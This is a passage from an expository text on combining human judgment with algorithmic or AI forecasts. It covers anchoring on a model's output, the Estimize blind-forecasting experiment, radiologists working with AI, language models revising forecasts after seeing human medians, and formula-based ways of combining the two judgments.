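Algorithms also did better than people when both had a fuller set of risk factors. More facts alone are therefore not enough to make people as accurate as an algorithm, because people also have to know how much each fact matters. But the algorithm had access to everything the participants saw, so the experiment couldn't test whether people help when they know something the algorithm doesn't, such as that someone has a broken leg. Like the studies Meehl reviewed, it also measured only how accurate people and algorithms were separately.

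### When people also decide what is right

Content reviewers check whether posts on an online platform break its rules, often alongside a classifier that scores the same posts. In principle, researchers could test reviewers the same way as doctors. They would have reviewers label posts before seeing the classifier's scores, then check whether the labels predict the right answer among posts with the same score. But the right answer usually comes from other people's labels. Whether a joke counts as harassment may depend on who labels it, unlike whether a defendant missed a court date.

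How much a reviewer seems to add to a classifier's prediction depends on how many other reviewers decide the official answer. Suppose a classifier gives each post in a group a 50% chance of breaking the rules. For half of these posts, 80% of reviewers would say the post breaks them, and for the other half only 20% would. If one other reviewer decides the official answer, a reviewer's label agrees with it 68% of the time. If the majority of five others decides, the agreement rises to 77%. Adding the same reviewer's labels to the classifier's score would lower the Brier score by 13% in the first case and by 28% in the second.

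Shared mistakes can also make reviewers look better than they are. If most reviewers don't know a coded insult, the official answer will be that a post containing it is acceptable. A reviewer who misses the insult will then be marked right, while a classifier that recognises it will be marked wrong. The X-ray results have a similar weakness, because the diagnosis treated as correct was the majority opinion of five other radiologists. Some of what the three radiologists seemed to add may have reflected habits they shared with those five.

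Fact-checking is the task closest to content review that has measured results. Using people's answers where the AI system was unsure gave a small gain in the study by Jain and colleagues and almost none in the broader follow-up by Xu and colleagues. Both studies combined the answers of several people, so a single reviewer would probably add less. The studies are also weak evidence about harassment or hate speech, where people can disagree about a post even when they agree on the facts.

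To find out what its reviewers add, a platform could have a separate panel set the official answers, with more time and context than reviewers normally get. The reviewers being tested would have to stay off the panel, or their labels would be compared with answers they helped set. It would also help to record how the panel split on each post, because disagreeing with a three-to-two majority is a different kind of error from disagreeing with all five members.

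## How far does seeing the model's output first destroy independence?

Many people who work with predictive software, like the 62 bail judges, see its output before they form their own forecast. This shifts their forecast towards the model's, but a strong, consistent shift does less harm than one that varies from case to case.

At the larger museum, the model's errors have an SD of 10 visitors, the person's have an SD of 15, and the two are independent. The best combination gives the person a weight of 0.31 and has an RMSE of 8.32. If the person sees the model's forecast first and answers with the midpoint between it and their own view, the variance of the answer's error is 0.25 × 225 + 0.25 × 100 = 81.25. The person's RMSE therefore falls from 15 to 9.01, below the model's 10. The covariance with the model's error is half the model's error variance, or 50, so the error correlation rises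 from 0 to 50/(10 × 9.01), or 0.55.

The combined forecast can still reach its earlier RMSE of 8.32. The person's own view makes up half of every answer, so giving the answer a weight of 0.62 gives that view its best weight of 0.31. A regression on past cases finds the right weight without anyone measuring how strongly the model's forecast pulls people's answers, provided that the people in those cases had also seen the model's forecast. If the answer kept the weight of 0.31 from when people forecast on their own, the combined RMSE would be 8.77.

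Da and Huang (2015), in a draft of *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, make a similar point about people who see each other's forecasts. Anyone who knows how much weight these people give to others' forecasts can work out their private views. If the weight is unknown, it is best to collect the private views directly.

A very strong pull is harder to undo in practice. If the person gives 90% of the weight to the model, their RMSE is 9.12 and the error correlation is 0.99. Getting back to 8.32 then takes a weight of 3.1 on the person and −2.1 on the model, which few organisations would be willing to use. If they keep both weights between 0 and 1, the best they can do is use the person's answer alone, which leaves the RMSE at 9.12.

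A weight of 3.1 also magnifies small errors. Suppose the person rounds every answer to the nearest 5 visitors. If they forecast without seeing the model's output, rounding raises the best combined RMSE only from 8.32 to 8.33. If they see it first and give it 90% of the weight, their own view typically moves the answer by less than 2 visitors, and rounding removes much of that. The best combined RMSE is then 9.0, even with unrestricted weights.

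### When the person's own view is gone for good

The table compares several ways a person might respond to the model's forecast. The last column shows the lowest RMSE achievable with fixed weights.

| What the person does | Person's RMSE | Error correlation with the model | Best combined RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts without seeing the model | 15.0 | 0 | 8.32 |
| Always gives the model 50% | 9.0 | 0.55 | 8.32 |
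| Always gives the model 90% | 9.1 | 0.99 | 8.32 |
| Gives the model 20% in half the cases and 80% in the others, at random | 10.5 | 0.48 | 8.80 |
| Ignores the model in half the cases and copies it in the others, at random | 12.7 | 0.39 | 9.20 |
| Always gives the model 50%, but works less carefully, so that their own view has an SD of 20 | 11.2 | 0.45 | 8.94 |

When the model's influence on a person's forecast varies at random from case to case, no single weight can correct for it. A weight large enough for cases where the person deferred to the model is too large for the others. And where the person copied the model, the record doesn't show what they would have thought without seeing its output.

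Less careful work does a different kind of damage because it loses information that reweighting can't recover. For example, an attendant who knows that a forecast is coming may not bother to look at the queue outside, so what they would have seen is never recorded.

The error correlation is a poor guide to these losses. It is highest for the person who always gives the model 90% weight, even though no information is lost in that case, and below 0.55 in every case with a permanent loss. A rise in the correlation after people start seeing the model shows that the model influenced them, but it doesn't measure how much of their own knowledge has been lost.

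A varying pull can even help if people rely on the model more when they have reason to. Suppose the person's own view has an error SD of 5 in half the cases and about 20.6 in the others, which still gives 15 overall. Someone who knew which cases were which, and weighted the model accordingly, would reach an RMSE of 7.1, lower than any fixed weights could achieve. Whether exposure helps or harms therefore depends on how people use what they see, which takes experiments to find out.

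### Hiding other people's forecasts

The best field evidence comes from forecasts that people made with and without seeing other people's. They made them on Estimize, a website where anyone can forecast a company's quarterly earnings per share. Estimize publishes the average as a consensus, which later users can see before they enter their own forecasts, much as an employee might see a model's output. About a third of the users studied were financial professionals, and many of the rest were students or worked in information technology.

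Da and Huang (2019), in the published version of *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, used the site's activity logs to see which users had opened the page showing other forecasts before submitting their own. Their main sample had 38,115 forecasts for 2,147 earnings announcements. For the same announcement, users who had looked were on average about 0.7 cents closer to the true figure. But the consensus was less accurate when more users had looked. Its error was an estimated 3.8 cents larger when everyone had looked than when nobody had. The median consensus error was 3 cents.

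Seeing earlier forecasts can make individual forecasters more accurate while making their average less accurate. Suppose three forecasters have independent private views, each with an error SD of 10 cents. If they don't see each other's forecasts, their average has an RMSE of 5.8 cents. If they instead forecast in turn, and the second and third each give half the weight to the average of the forecasts so far, the second forecaster's RMSE falls to 7.1 cents and the third's to 6.4. But the RMSE of the average of all three forecasts rises to 6.8 cents, because the first person's private view now has 62.5% of the weight in that average and the third person's has only 17%.

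Estimize users chose whether to look at others' forecasts, and those who looked may have had less information of their own. So in 2015 Da and Huang arranged an experiment with the site, which hid other users' forecasts for randomly selected stocks from randomly selected users. The researchers paired each blind forecast with the nearest one in time from a user who could see everything, and kept the 103 announcements that had at least 15 pairs.

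The individual blind forecasts were less accurate by about 0.2 cents, but their consensus was more accurate in 62 of the 103 announcements. Da and Huang give a p-value below 0.0001 for this result, but an ordinary sign test on those counts gives about 0.02. The blind users weren't fully independent, because they could still see the consensus of Wall Street analysts. Hiding that as well might have made a larger difference, or it might have led to some badly informed guesses.

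The standard deviation of forecasts was 11% lower among users who could see others' forecasts than among blind users. From this we can roughly estimate how much the error correlation between users changed. If forecasters are equally accurate and any two have an error correlation of r, the variance of their forecasts around the consensus is proportional to 1 − r. An 11% lower standard deviation therefore means that 1 − r is about a fifth lower. If r was 0.5 among blind users, it was about 0.6 among the others. By the earlier formula, even an unlimited number of forecasters would then be worth only about 1.65 independent ones instead of 2.

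### Why the consensus suffers

Da and Huang explain the result with an identity that holds for any simple average:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − average squared distance of the individuals from the average

The second term on the right is the *diversity* of the forecasts. For the algorithm and Boris at the first museum, the individual MSEs average 26 and the diversity is 13, which leaves an MSE of 13. For the algorithm and Anna, the individual MSEs also average 26 but the diversity is only 1, which leaves 25. Seeing other forecasts reduces both the individual errors and the diversity, and the combined forecast gets worse if the diversity falls more, as it did on Estimize.

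The result could be different for a model and a much weaker human. In the running example, a simple average of the two independent forecasts has an RMSE of 9.0. If the person first moves halfway towards the model's forecast, the RMSE of the average falls to 8.4. This anchoring helps because it cuts the weight on the person's own view from 50%, which is too high for the weaker forecaster, to 25%, which is closer to the best weight of 31%. If the person and the model both had an error SD of 10, the same move would raise the RMSE of the average from 7.1 to 7.9. Estimize users are probably closer to each other in accuracy, so the finding that blind forecasts make a better average applies best to groups of roughly equal forecasters.

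The users whose forecasts others viewed most were no more accurate than the rest. Later forecasts still moved towards theirs, so their early mistakes stayed in the final consensus. This influence would matter less if people followed the best forecasters.

### Letting people revise

Once a blind user had submitted a forecast, the site showed them the other forecasts and let them revise their own. For 13 stocks in the pilot experiment, Da and Huang compared the consensus of the blind forecasts with the consensus after revisions. The blind consensus was more accurate for ten stocks, less accurate for two, and equally accurate for one.

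Most of the differences were tiny, however. For Apple, the gap was a hundredth of a cent. The largest difference was for the drug company Gilead, where the revisions brought the consensus 2.9 cents closer to the true figure and cancelled out almost all the gains of the blind consensus on other stocks. Over the 13 stocks, the average absolute error was 22.9 cents for both the blind and the revised consensus. The pilot therefore shows that the blind consensus was usually slightly better, but not that it was noticeably better.

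In 104 forecasts from the pilot, Da and Huang found that users moved on average about 53% of the way from their blind forecast to the consensus, close to the halfway move in the running example. The gap to the consensus explained just under half of the variation in how far users moved. Some users must therefore have moved much more than others, and reweighting can't undo that kind of variation.

Estimize switched to blind forecasting for everyone in November 2015. Its consensus beat Wall Street's 56.7% of the time before the experiment and 64.1% of the time in the year after the switch, for the same 1,641 stocks. For stocks with more than 30 forecasts, the improvement was smaller and could have been due to chance. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as better forecasters joining the site, but the improvement persisted when Da and Huang compared announcements with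 similar numbers of forecasts.

### When everyone gets the same advice

A company that gives all its staff the same AI system creates a similar problem, because one wrong answer reaches everybody. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Will humans-in-the-loop become borgs?*, using a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation. AI advice made individuals more accurate, but it also made their answers more alike and led each person to contribute less *unique human knowledge*, meaning what people know that the AI doesn't.

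The researchers then used the experimental data to simulate groups. Groups of people who had received AI advice were far less effective than groups of people who had not. The size of this loss depends on how the simulation combined people's answers.

The size of the group matters a great deal, as the earlier example shows. The software is right on 90% of scans and each doctor on 80%, all independently. Suppose each doctor sees the software's answer and adopts it on a random half of the scans.

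| | Without seeing the software | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor's accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| One doctor's accuracy when the software is wrong | 80% | 40% |
| Majority of 3 doctors | 89.6% | 91.0% |
| Majority of 11 doctors | 98.8% | 92.4% |

One doctor gains 5 points, and a group of three still gains a little. A group of eleven loses more than 6 points, because its majority now usually repeats the software's mistakes. In practice, doctors also share mistakes that have nothing to do with the software, so eleven of them would score below 98.8% without it and lose less by seeing its output. When a hospital has only one doctor read each scan, there is no majority vote to weaken, and the concern is whether that doctor still catches the software's errors.

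Fügener and colleagues suggest personalising the AI's advice. They report that such changes work well for individuals and also preserve the benefit of groups.

### Radiologists who read the X-ray first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether it matters when radiologists see an AI's results. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven worked model-first, with the AI's results on the screen from the start. The other eight worked human-first, recording a provisional reading of each X-ray before they saw the AI's results and could change their answers.

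The AI gave a confidence level for every finding and put a red flag on those at 60% or above. A finding at 61% looks much the same on the X-ray as one at 59%, so comparing findings on either side of the threshold tests for anchoring. The model-first radiologists reported 20% of findings just below the threshold as present and 48% of those just above it. For the human-first radiologists, the increase was from 25% to 40%. The AI had hardly changed the human-first group's answers, so that group may have been responding partly to the findings themselves. The extra increase in the model-first group is more likely to come from the flag.

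The effect was modest overall. The final answers matched the AI's for 91% of findings in the model-first group and 89% in the human-first group. The AI was right 94% of the time, the model-first group 91% and the human-first group 90%. These accuracies look high because only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have been right 93% of the time. Accuracy was also measured against the majority opinion of 10 to 13 other radiologists, on X-rays that the researchers had chosen because radiologists tended to disagree about them.

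Agreement alone doesn't show whether people and the AI make the same mistakes, but these figures are enough for an estimate. When every answer is either "present" or "absent", the share of findings that both get right is

(radiologist's accuracy + AI's accuracy + agreement − 1) / 2

This gives 88.0% for the model-first group and 86.5% for the human-first group. The correlations of correctness are then about 0.36 and 0.27, though rounding in the published percentages could shift either by almost 0.1.

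The pattern was similar on findings that radiologists normally agree about. The model-first group was right 96% of the time when the AI was right and 62% when it was wrong, compared with 94% and 66% for the human-first group. If the AI was wrong on 6% of these findings too, the correlations between human and AI errors are 0.34 for the model-first group and 0.25 for the human-first group.

Seeing the AI's answers first therefore seems to have raised the error correlation by roughly 0.1, though with so few radiologists the true change could be close to zero or about twice as large. Most of the correlation was present without it. The human-first group's errors had a correlation of at least 0.25 with the AI's, even though the group recorded almost all its answers before seeing the AI's. The X-rays probably caused more of the shared mistakes than anchoring did.

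There is little sign that the model-first radiologists stopped searching for themselves. If they had, they should have reported noticeably fewer of the findings that the AI hadn't flagged. They reported 7% of these as present, against 8% in the human-first group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups also spent about the same time on each image, a little over three minutes on average. But the participants knew they were in a study, and people might search less after months of working with a reliable system.

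Anchoring was also weaker for critical findings, where it would have been most dangerous. When the AI flagged a critical finding, the two groups reported it at almost the same rate, 67% and 65%, compared with 76% and 65% for other flagged findings.

### Clinging to a first answer

Recording a judgment first can make people too reluctant to change it. The human-first radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, and they changed their minds in just 5% of the cases where they disagreed with the AI. Yet the accuracy and agreement figures imply that the AI was right in about two-thirds of the disagreements that remained.

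Fogliato and colleagues suggest that going back over a finished reading feels like an interruption. They also cite psychological research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision and feel more regret when they do, even if reversing it improves the outcome. The human-first radiologists found the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the model-first group. The human-first group was also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. For findings they had reported but the AI hadn't flagged, they wanted one 6% of the time, compared with 11% for the model-first group.

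So a human-first workflow can keep a person's judgment independent and then waste the model's forecast. In the running example, a person who won't move from their own view has an RMSE of 15, while one who moves halfway to the model's forecast has an RMSE of 9.0. If the person's final answer is all that anyone will use, it is better to show them the model's forecast first. The human-first order helps when somebody keeps the provisional judgment and combines it with the model's output, which lowers the RMSE to 8.32. The person's stubbornness then doesn't matter, because the combination uses only the provisional judgment.

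Other experiments on order have produced mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues describe three earlier ones with members of the public. In one, people were slightly more accurate when they made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's recommendation. Another found no anchoring and no difference in accuracy. In the third, people who answered first were less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. Albright's bail study found a larger effect, but it compared different recommendations, not different orders. A recommendation from a court's official tool may also be harder to ignore than advice in an experiment, because a judge might later have to justify departing from it.

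### Language models that see the human forecast

Anchoring can also work in the opposite direction, when a model receives a human forecast before it gives its final answer. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) tested this in the second of its two studies, with GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading language models of 2023. Each model made three forecasts for each of 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus forecasting tournament, on subjects such as interest rates, the Middle East and literary prizes. After each forecast, it received the median human forecast and an instruction to revise its own if appropriate.

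| | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score before seeing the human median | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Brier score after seeing it | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Simple average of the first forecast and the human median | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Schoenegger and colleagues report that seeing the human median improved the models' forecasts by between 17% and 28%, but simply averaging each model's first forecast with the human median would have worked even better.

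The models sensibly revised their forecasts more when the human median was further away, with correlations of 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for Claude 2. About a quarter of the variation in the revisions remains unexplained by that distance. The scores are consistent with the models usually moving less than halfway to the human median, although their instructions included a warning that a single forecaster rarely beats the crowd. That would resemble, in milder form, the radiologists' reluctance to change a recorded answer.

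The advantage of the simple average is less certain than it looks because Schoenegger and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison in advance, and their test treated the three forecasts of each question as separate evidence, although they share an outcome. The result also doesn't show that the models added anything to the human median, which may have deserved much more than half the weight. The researchers collected that median after the human forecasters had been able to see the crowd's prediction and update their own, so it was already well informed.

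More recent systems may make better use of a forecast they are shown. The AI forecaster that Alur and colleagues tested in 2025 probably gained slightly more from seeing the market price than it would have from a fixed weighting. A system that can search the news may find out why the price differs from its own forecast and adjust its forecast accordingly. GPT-4 and Claude 2 had only their training data and the text of the question.

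Making better use of another forecast doesn't make a forecaster's errors more independent of it. When Byun and Wilder gave GPT-5 a summary of the human forecasts, 1 − ρ fell from 0.037 to 0.005, so most of the difference between the model's errors and the human ones disappeared. The doubts about that dataset apply here too.

With a language model, the loss of independence is easy to avoid, because an organisation can run the same model twice, once with the human forecast and once without it, and keep both answers. A person who has seen the model's forecast can't go back to not knowing it, so they have to record their own judgment first.

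## Who should combine the two judgments, the person or a formula?

An organisation must decide whether people record their own judgment before seeing the model's and, separately, whether a person or a formula then combines the two. *Mechanical combination* means merging two recorded judgments with a fixed formula instead of in someone's head. Bates and Granger combined two airline forecasts with a formula, whereas a bail judge who sees a risk score has to combine it with their own impressions. The radiologists at Mars recorded a provisional reading and also made the final call themselves, so recording a judgment first doesn't determine who combines it with the model's.

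If the person records a judgment before seeing the model's output, either the person or a formula can combine the two, and the organisation can test both methods on the same cases. Without that record, a formula can only use an answer that the model's output has already influenced.

### When people have the final say

In most experiments on people and AI, the person combines the two judgments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. To compare tasks with different scales, the researchers used Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation across participants.

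| People with AI compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People alone, where they were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI alone, where it was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The AI usually helped people, but on average the more accurate of the two, person or AI, did better alone than they did together. Where the AI was more accurate, people working with it did clearly worse than the AI alone.

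Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with two tasks from the same set of experiments. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. On classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. People would be expected to score 69% on the reviews if they followed the AI on nearly four-fifths of them, regardless of which answer was right. With the birds, they must often have recognised which answer to trust. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to rely on it.

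These results provide little evidence about formulas, because in more than 95% of the systems the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The comparison is also slightly harsh on the combined systems, because luck partly determines whether the person or the AI did better in a given experiment.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). Only 171 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so some of the numbers may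 be wrong. The analysis included only peer-reviewed studies, so most probably used older models than those available in late 2026.

### Rejecting a good lie detector

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people made a good model's output worse. The 373 participants read statements about surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines, and rated how likely each was to be true. Each statement appeared next to a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector. For about half the participants, the researchers made 89% of its verdicts correct.

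The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives 0.5. The AI's ratings had an AUC of 0.90, but the people who saw them scored only 0.76. In the other group, where the AI was right 54% of the time, people scored 0.57 and the AI scored 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

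People were especially reluctant to accept that a statement was a lie. When the accurate AI called a statement a lie, they moved its rating an average of 17 points out of 100 towards "true". When it called a statement true, they moved the rating less than 3 points the other way. The more confident the AI was that a statement was a lie, the further people moved its rating. The scale may explain part of this, since anyone who prefers moderate ratings has further to move from an extreme one. But people's adjustments to "true" verdicts didn't grow with the AI's confidence in the same way.

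Because people saw the verdict with each statement, nobody knows what they would have answered without it. People usually detect lies about as well as chance, so a formula would probably have given their unaided ratings very little weight and stayed close to the AI's 0.90.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Another mistake people make when they merge judgments is *correlation neglect*, treating overlapping sources as if they were independent. Suppose the museum normally gets 100 visitors, and the model forecasts 120 because a school has booked a visit. An attendant who knows about the same booking also expects 120. If the attendant treats the model's forecast as separate evidence of a busy day and raises their own forecast to 140, they have counted the school twice.

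*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports this mistake among 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities for each condition, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged by the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. Seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, but seeing the clinical history did. The AI had no access to that history, so the radiologists had useful information to add.

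Their own probabilities moved towards the AI's, so they did not ignore it. Its help improved their diagnoses when it was very confident but made them worse when it was uncertain. More information would never, on average, worsen the diagnoses of someone who combined it correctly.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers compared readings of the same patient by the same radiologist with and without the AI. In one version of the experiment, the two readings were at least two weeks apart. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own view, although both came largely from the same X-ray. According to the researchers' theory, the first mistake would only reduce the AI's benefit, but the second can leave radiologists worse off than without the AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on how people revise their beliefs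 after AI advice, also finds that they give the advice too little weight.

### How much overlap is too much?

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) calculate how much harm correlation neglect does. In their model, a person and an AI estimate the same quantity, each by averaging equally informative cues. The more cues each has, the higher its *precision*, which is one divided by the variance of its error. Prior knowledge, such as the museum's long-run average, also has a precision.

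The person weights the prior, their own estimate and the AI's in proportion to these precisions. That would be correct if all the AI's cues were new to them. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If τ_A is the AI's precision and T is the sum of all three precisions, the person's final estimate has an expected MSE of

1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

Suppose the prior and the person each have a precision of 1, and the AI has a precision of 4. T is then 6, so the MSE is 0.167 + 0.222λ. Combining the AI's estimate with only the prior gives an MSE of 1/5, or 0.2. The person therefore does worse than that combination if the overlap, λ, is above 0.15.

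An overlap of 0.15 is larger than it sounds, because it means the AI has 60% of the person's cues. The maximum overlap in this example is 0.25. The AI has four times as many cues as the person, so even if it had all of the person's cues, they would make up only a quarter of its own.

| Overlap (λ) | Share of the person's cues that the AI has | MSE if the person neglects the overlap | MSE with the best weights | MSE of the AI alone |
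|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.200 |
| 0.10 | 40% | 0.189 | 0.186 | 0.200 |
| 0.15 | 60% | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.200 |
| 0.20 | 80% | 0.211 | 0.198 | 0.200 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Without the AI, the person would have an MSE of 0.5, so the AI helps the person at every level of overlap in the table, even where the person makes the AI's estimate worse. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in both their meta-analyses. The best weights, which a regression on past cases can estimate, prevent the person from making the AI's estimate worse.

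If the person also underrates the AI, as the radiologists did, the results get much worse. A person who treats the AI as no more precise than themselves has an MSE of 0.25 even with no overlap, which is worse than the AI alone. In this example, giving the AI too little weight increases the error more than double counting does.

The AI makes the person less accurate than they would be alone only if the person already has more than half of the AI's cues and the AI is also fairly weak. For example, if the AI's precision is 0.5 and the person already has three-quarters of its cues, the person's MSE rises from 0.50 to 0.52.

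Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people keep neglecting the overlap, using the AI alone will eventually be better. This assumes that the AI's precision keeps rising while λ stays the same, but an AI may run out of cues it can access. At an overlap of 0.10, its precision would have to rise from 4 to about 5.7 before it did better alone. If only someone in the building can see the remaining cues, the AI may never reach that precision.

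### When overriding the model helps

Even a person who makes these mistakes can improve on a model if they know when to overrule it. Campagner and colleagues derive a condition for this, assuming that people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it. The final decisions then differ from the AI's only where a person overruled it. Each override adds a correct answer if the person was right and loses one if they were wrong, so the final decisions beat the AI's only if overrides are right more often than wrong.

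The final decisions also beat the person's first answers only if switches to the AI's answer are right more often than wrong. When the AI is more accurate than the person, this second condition follows from the first, because decisions that beat the AI must also beat the person.

In Campagner and colleagues' seven clinical studies, the clinicians also made the final decision after seeing the AI's diagnosis. The table shows how often their overrides were right, calculated from the counts.

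| Task | More accurate alone | Accuracy of final decisions | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | AI, 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart recordings (ECG) | AI, 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | AI, 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | AI, 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Spinal X-rays | Clinicians, 79% | 88% | 83% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | Clinicians, 83% | 84% | 59% |
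| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | Clinicians, 77% | 80% | 79% |

The final decisions were worse than the AI's in the four studies where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, but better than either the AI's or the clinicians' own in the three where the clinicians were more accurate. In all seven, when clinicians switched to the AI's answer, they were right more often than wrong, so the difference came from the cases where they overrode the AI.

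In the four failures that Campagner and colleagues report, clinicians often overruled the AI, and their overrides were wrong more often than right. The researchers describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts suggest a different problem. In the knee MRI study, the radiologists disagreed with the AI on 507 readings and kept their own answer on 440, of which 202 were right and 238 were wrong. In the other three failures, clinicians kept their answer in 68% to 74% of disagreements. We would expect this when the AI is right in most disagreements and people are reluctant to give up a recorded answer.

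All four failures involved simulated AI, while the two real systems both improved on the clinicians' first judgments. A real system's mistakes may be easier to recognise than mistakes an experimenter has inserted. The colorectal study is the best evidence for this, because the spinal X-ray study was very small. When its endoscopists disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer only 47% of the time, and they were right in 79% of those cases.

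The condition also differs from practice because clinicians sometimes changed an answer that the AI had agreed with. In the colorectal study, these changes corrected 245 shared mistakes but made 173 correct answers wrong. That net gain of 72 accounted for about a fifth of the improvement over the endoscopists' first answers. Looking at the clip a second time may have helped by itself.

Outside experiments, it is hard to tell whether an override was right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) follows 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. They agreed with the AI in 97% of the cases where it found no clot, but in only 84% of those where it found one. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't found, both found no clot in 54% of later scans. Some of those diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment could also have cleared the clot before the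 later scan.

### What a formula could do with the same judgments

Once people have recorded their own answers, a formula can combine them with the model's and avoid both the reluctance to switch and the double counting. With yes-or-no answers, the obvious formula is to follow whichever of the two has been more accurate. In the clinical studies, this would have beaten the clinicians' final decisions in four comparisons and lost in three. It would have lost on the colorectal clips, where the endoscopists' first answers were right 77% of the time and their final decisions 80%. Unlike the formula, the endoscopists could look at the clip again and decide whether the AI was right.

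The formula has an advantage in this comparison because it uses information about which judge was better on the same cases, but it also has very little information to combine. A formula can do more with numerical forecasts or confidence ratings, as Blattberg and Hoch's results for managers and models showed.

The kind of formula matters too. Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, compared several ways of using planners' judgment to forecast product demand. Their own method, Human-Guided Learning, repeatedly adjusts the weights on human judgments and model predictions while it trains a model. It was more accurate than letting planners adjust the model's forecast, using an ordinary forecast combination, or treating the planners' judgments as another input to the model. So if an organisation finds no benefit from one method of combining, its staff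 may still know something useful.

### Asking for an adjustment instead of a forecast

A formula's accuracy also depends on what people are asked to provide. To give a full forecast, they have to process everything the model has already processed, which they usually do less consistently. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) propose asking people only how much the algorithm's forecast should change to account for information that they have and the algorithm doesn't use. They prove that, when people make random errors, asking for this *private information adjustment* produces more accurate predictions than asking for a full forecast.

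At the larger museum, for example, the model has an error SD of 10 visitors. Suppose the attendants know things that the model leaves out, and these account for a part of its error that has an SD of 6. Their full forecasts have an error SD of 15, mainly because the attendants allow inconsistently for the weather and the day of the week. If their random errors are unrelated to anything else, the best combination gives their forecasts a weight of 0.18 and has an RMSE of 9.67.

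Now the museum asks the attendants only for an adjustment. If the random error in their answers has an SD of 4, the best combination has an RMSE of 8.67, which would fall to 8 if they made no random error. The attendants have the same knowledge as before, but their answers no longer include their errors about the weather. The improvement would be smaller if they found adjustments hard to estimate.

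People also have to know what the model already uses, or they will count the same evidence twice. The museum could avoid this by giving staff a list of the model's inputs. It could still withhold the forecast so that staff don't anchor on it.

Asking for an adjustment may also help with a habit that Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong call *naïve advice weighting*. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, they propose that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weight whether or not they have valuable private information. Suppose an attendant always gives their own prediction a weight of 30%. One day, the model forecasts 100 visitors, but the attendant knows that a cruise ship is bringing 40 more, so they expect 140. Their answer is 112, which is far too low. The next day, they have no private information but happen to guess 110 when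 the model forecasts 100. Their answer is 103, and the extra 3 visitors are noise.

A formula with fixed weights has the same weakness if it uses full forecasts, because it treats a guess of 110 the same as a well-founded forecast of 110. If the attendant reported adjustments instead, they would be 40 on the first day and 0 on the second, so the formula could give them a high weight without adding noise on ordinary days. A simpler version would ask people whether they have any information the model lacks, and use their forecasts only if they do.

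### Giving each case to one of them

Agarwal and colleagues instead propose using the AI's prediction to decide who should handle each case, because radiologists in their experiment combined the AI's predictions with their own so poorly. A case could go to a radiologist alone, the AI alone, or a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. Accounting for both accuracy and the cost of radiologists' time, they found that most cases should go to a radiologist alone or the AI alone. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI help.

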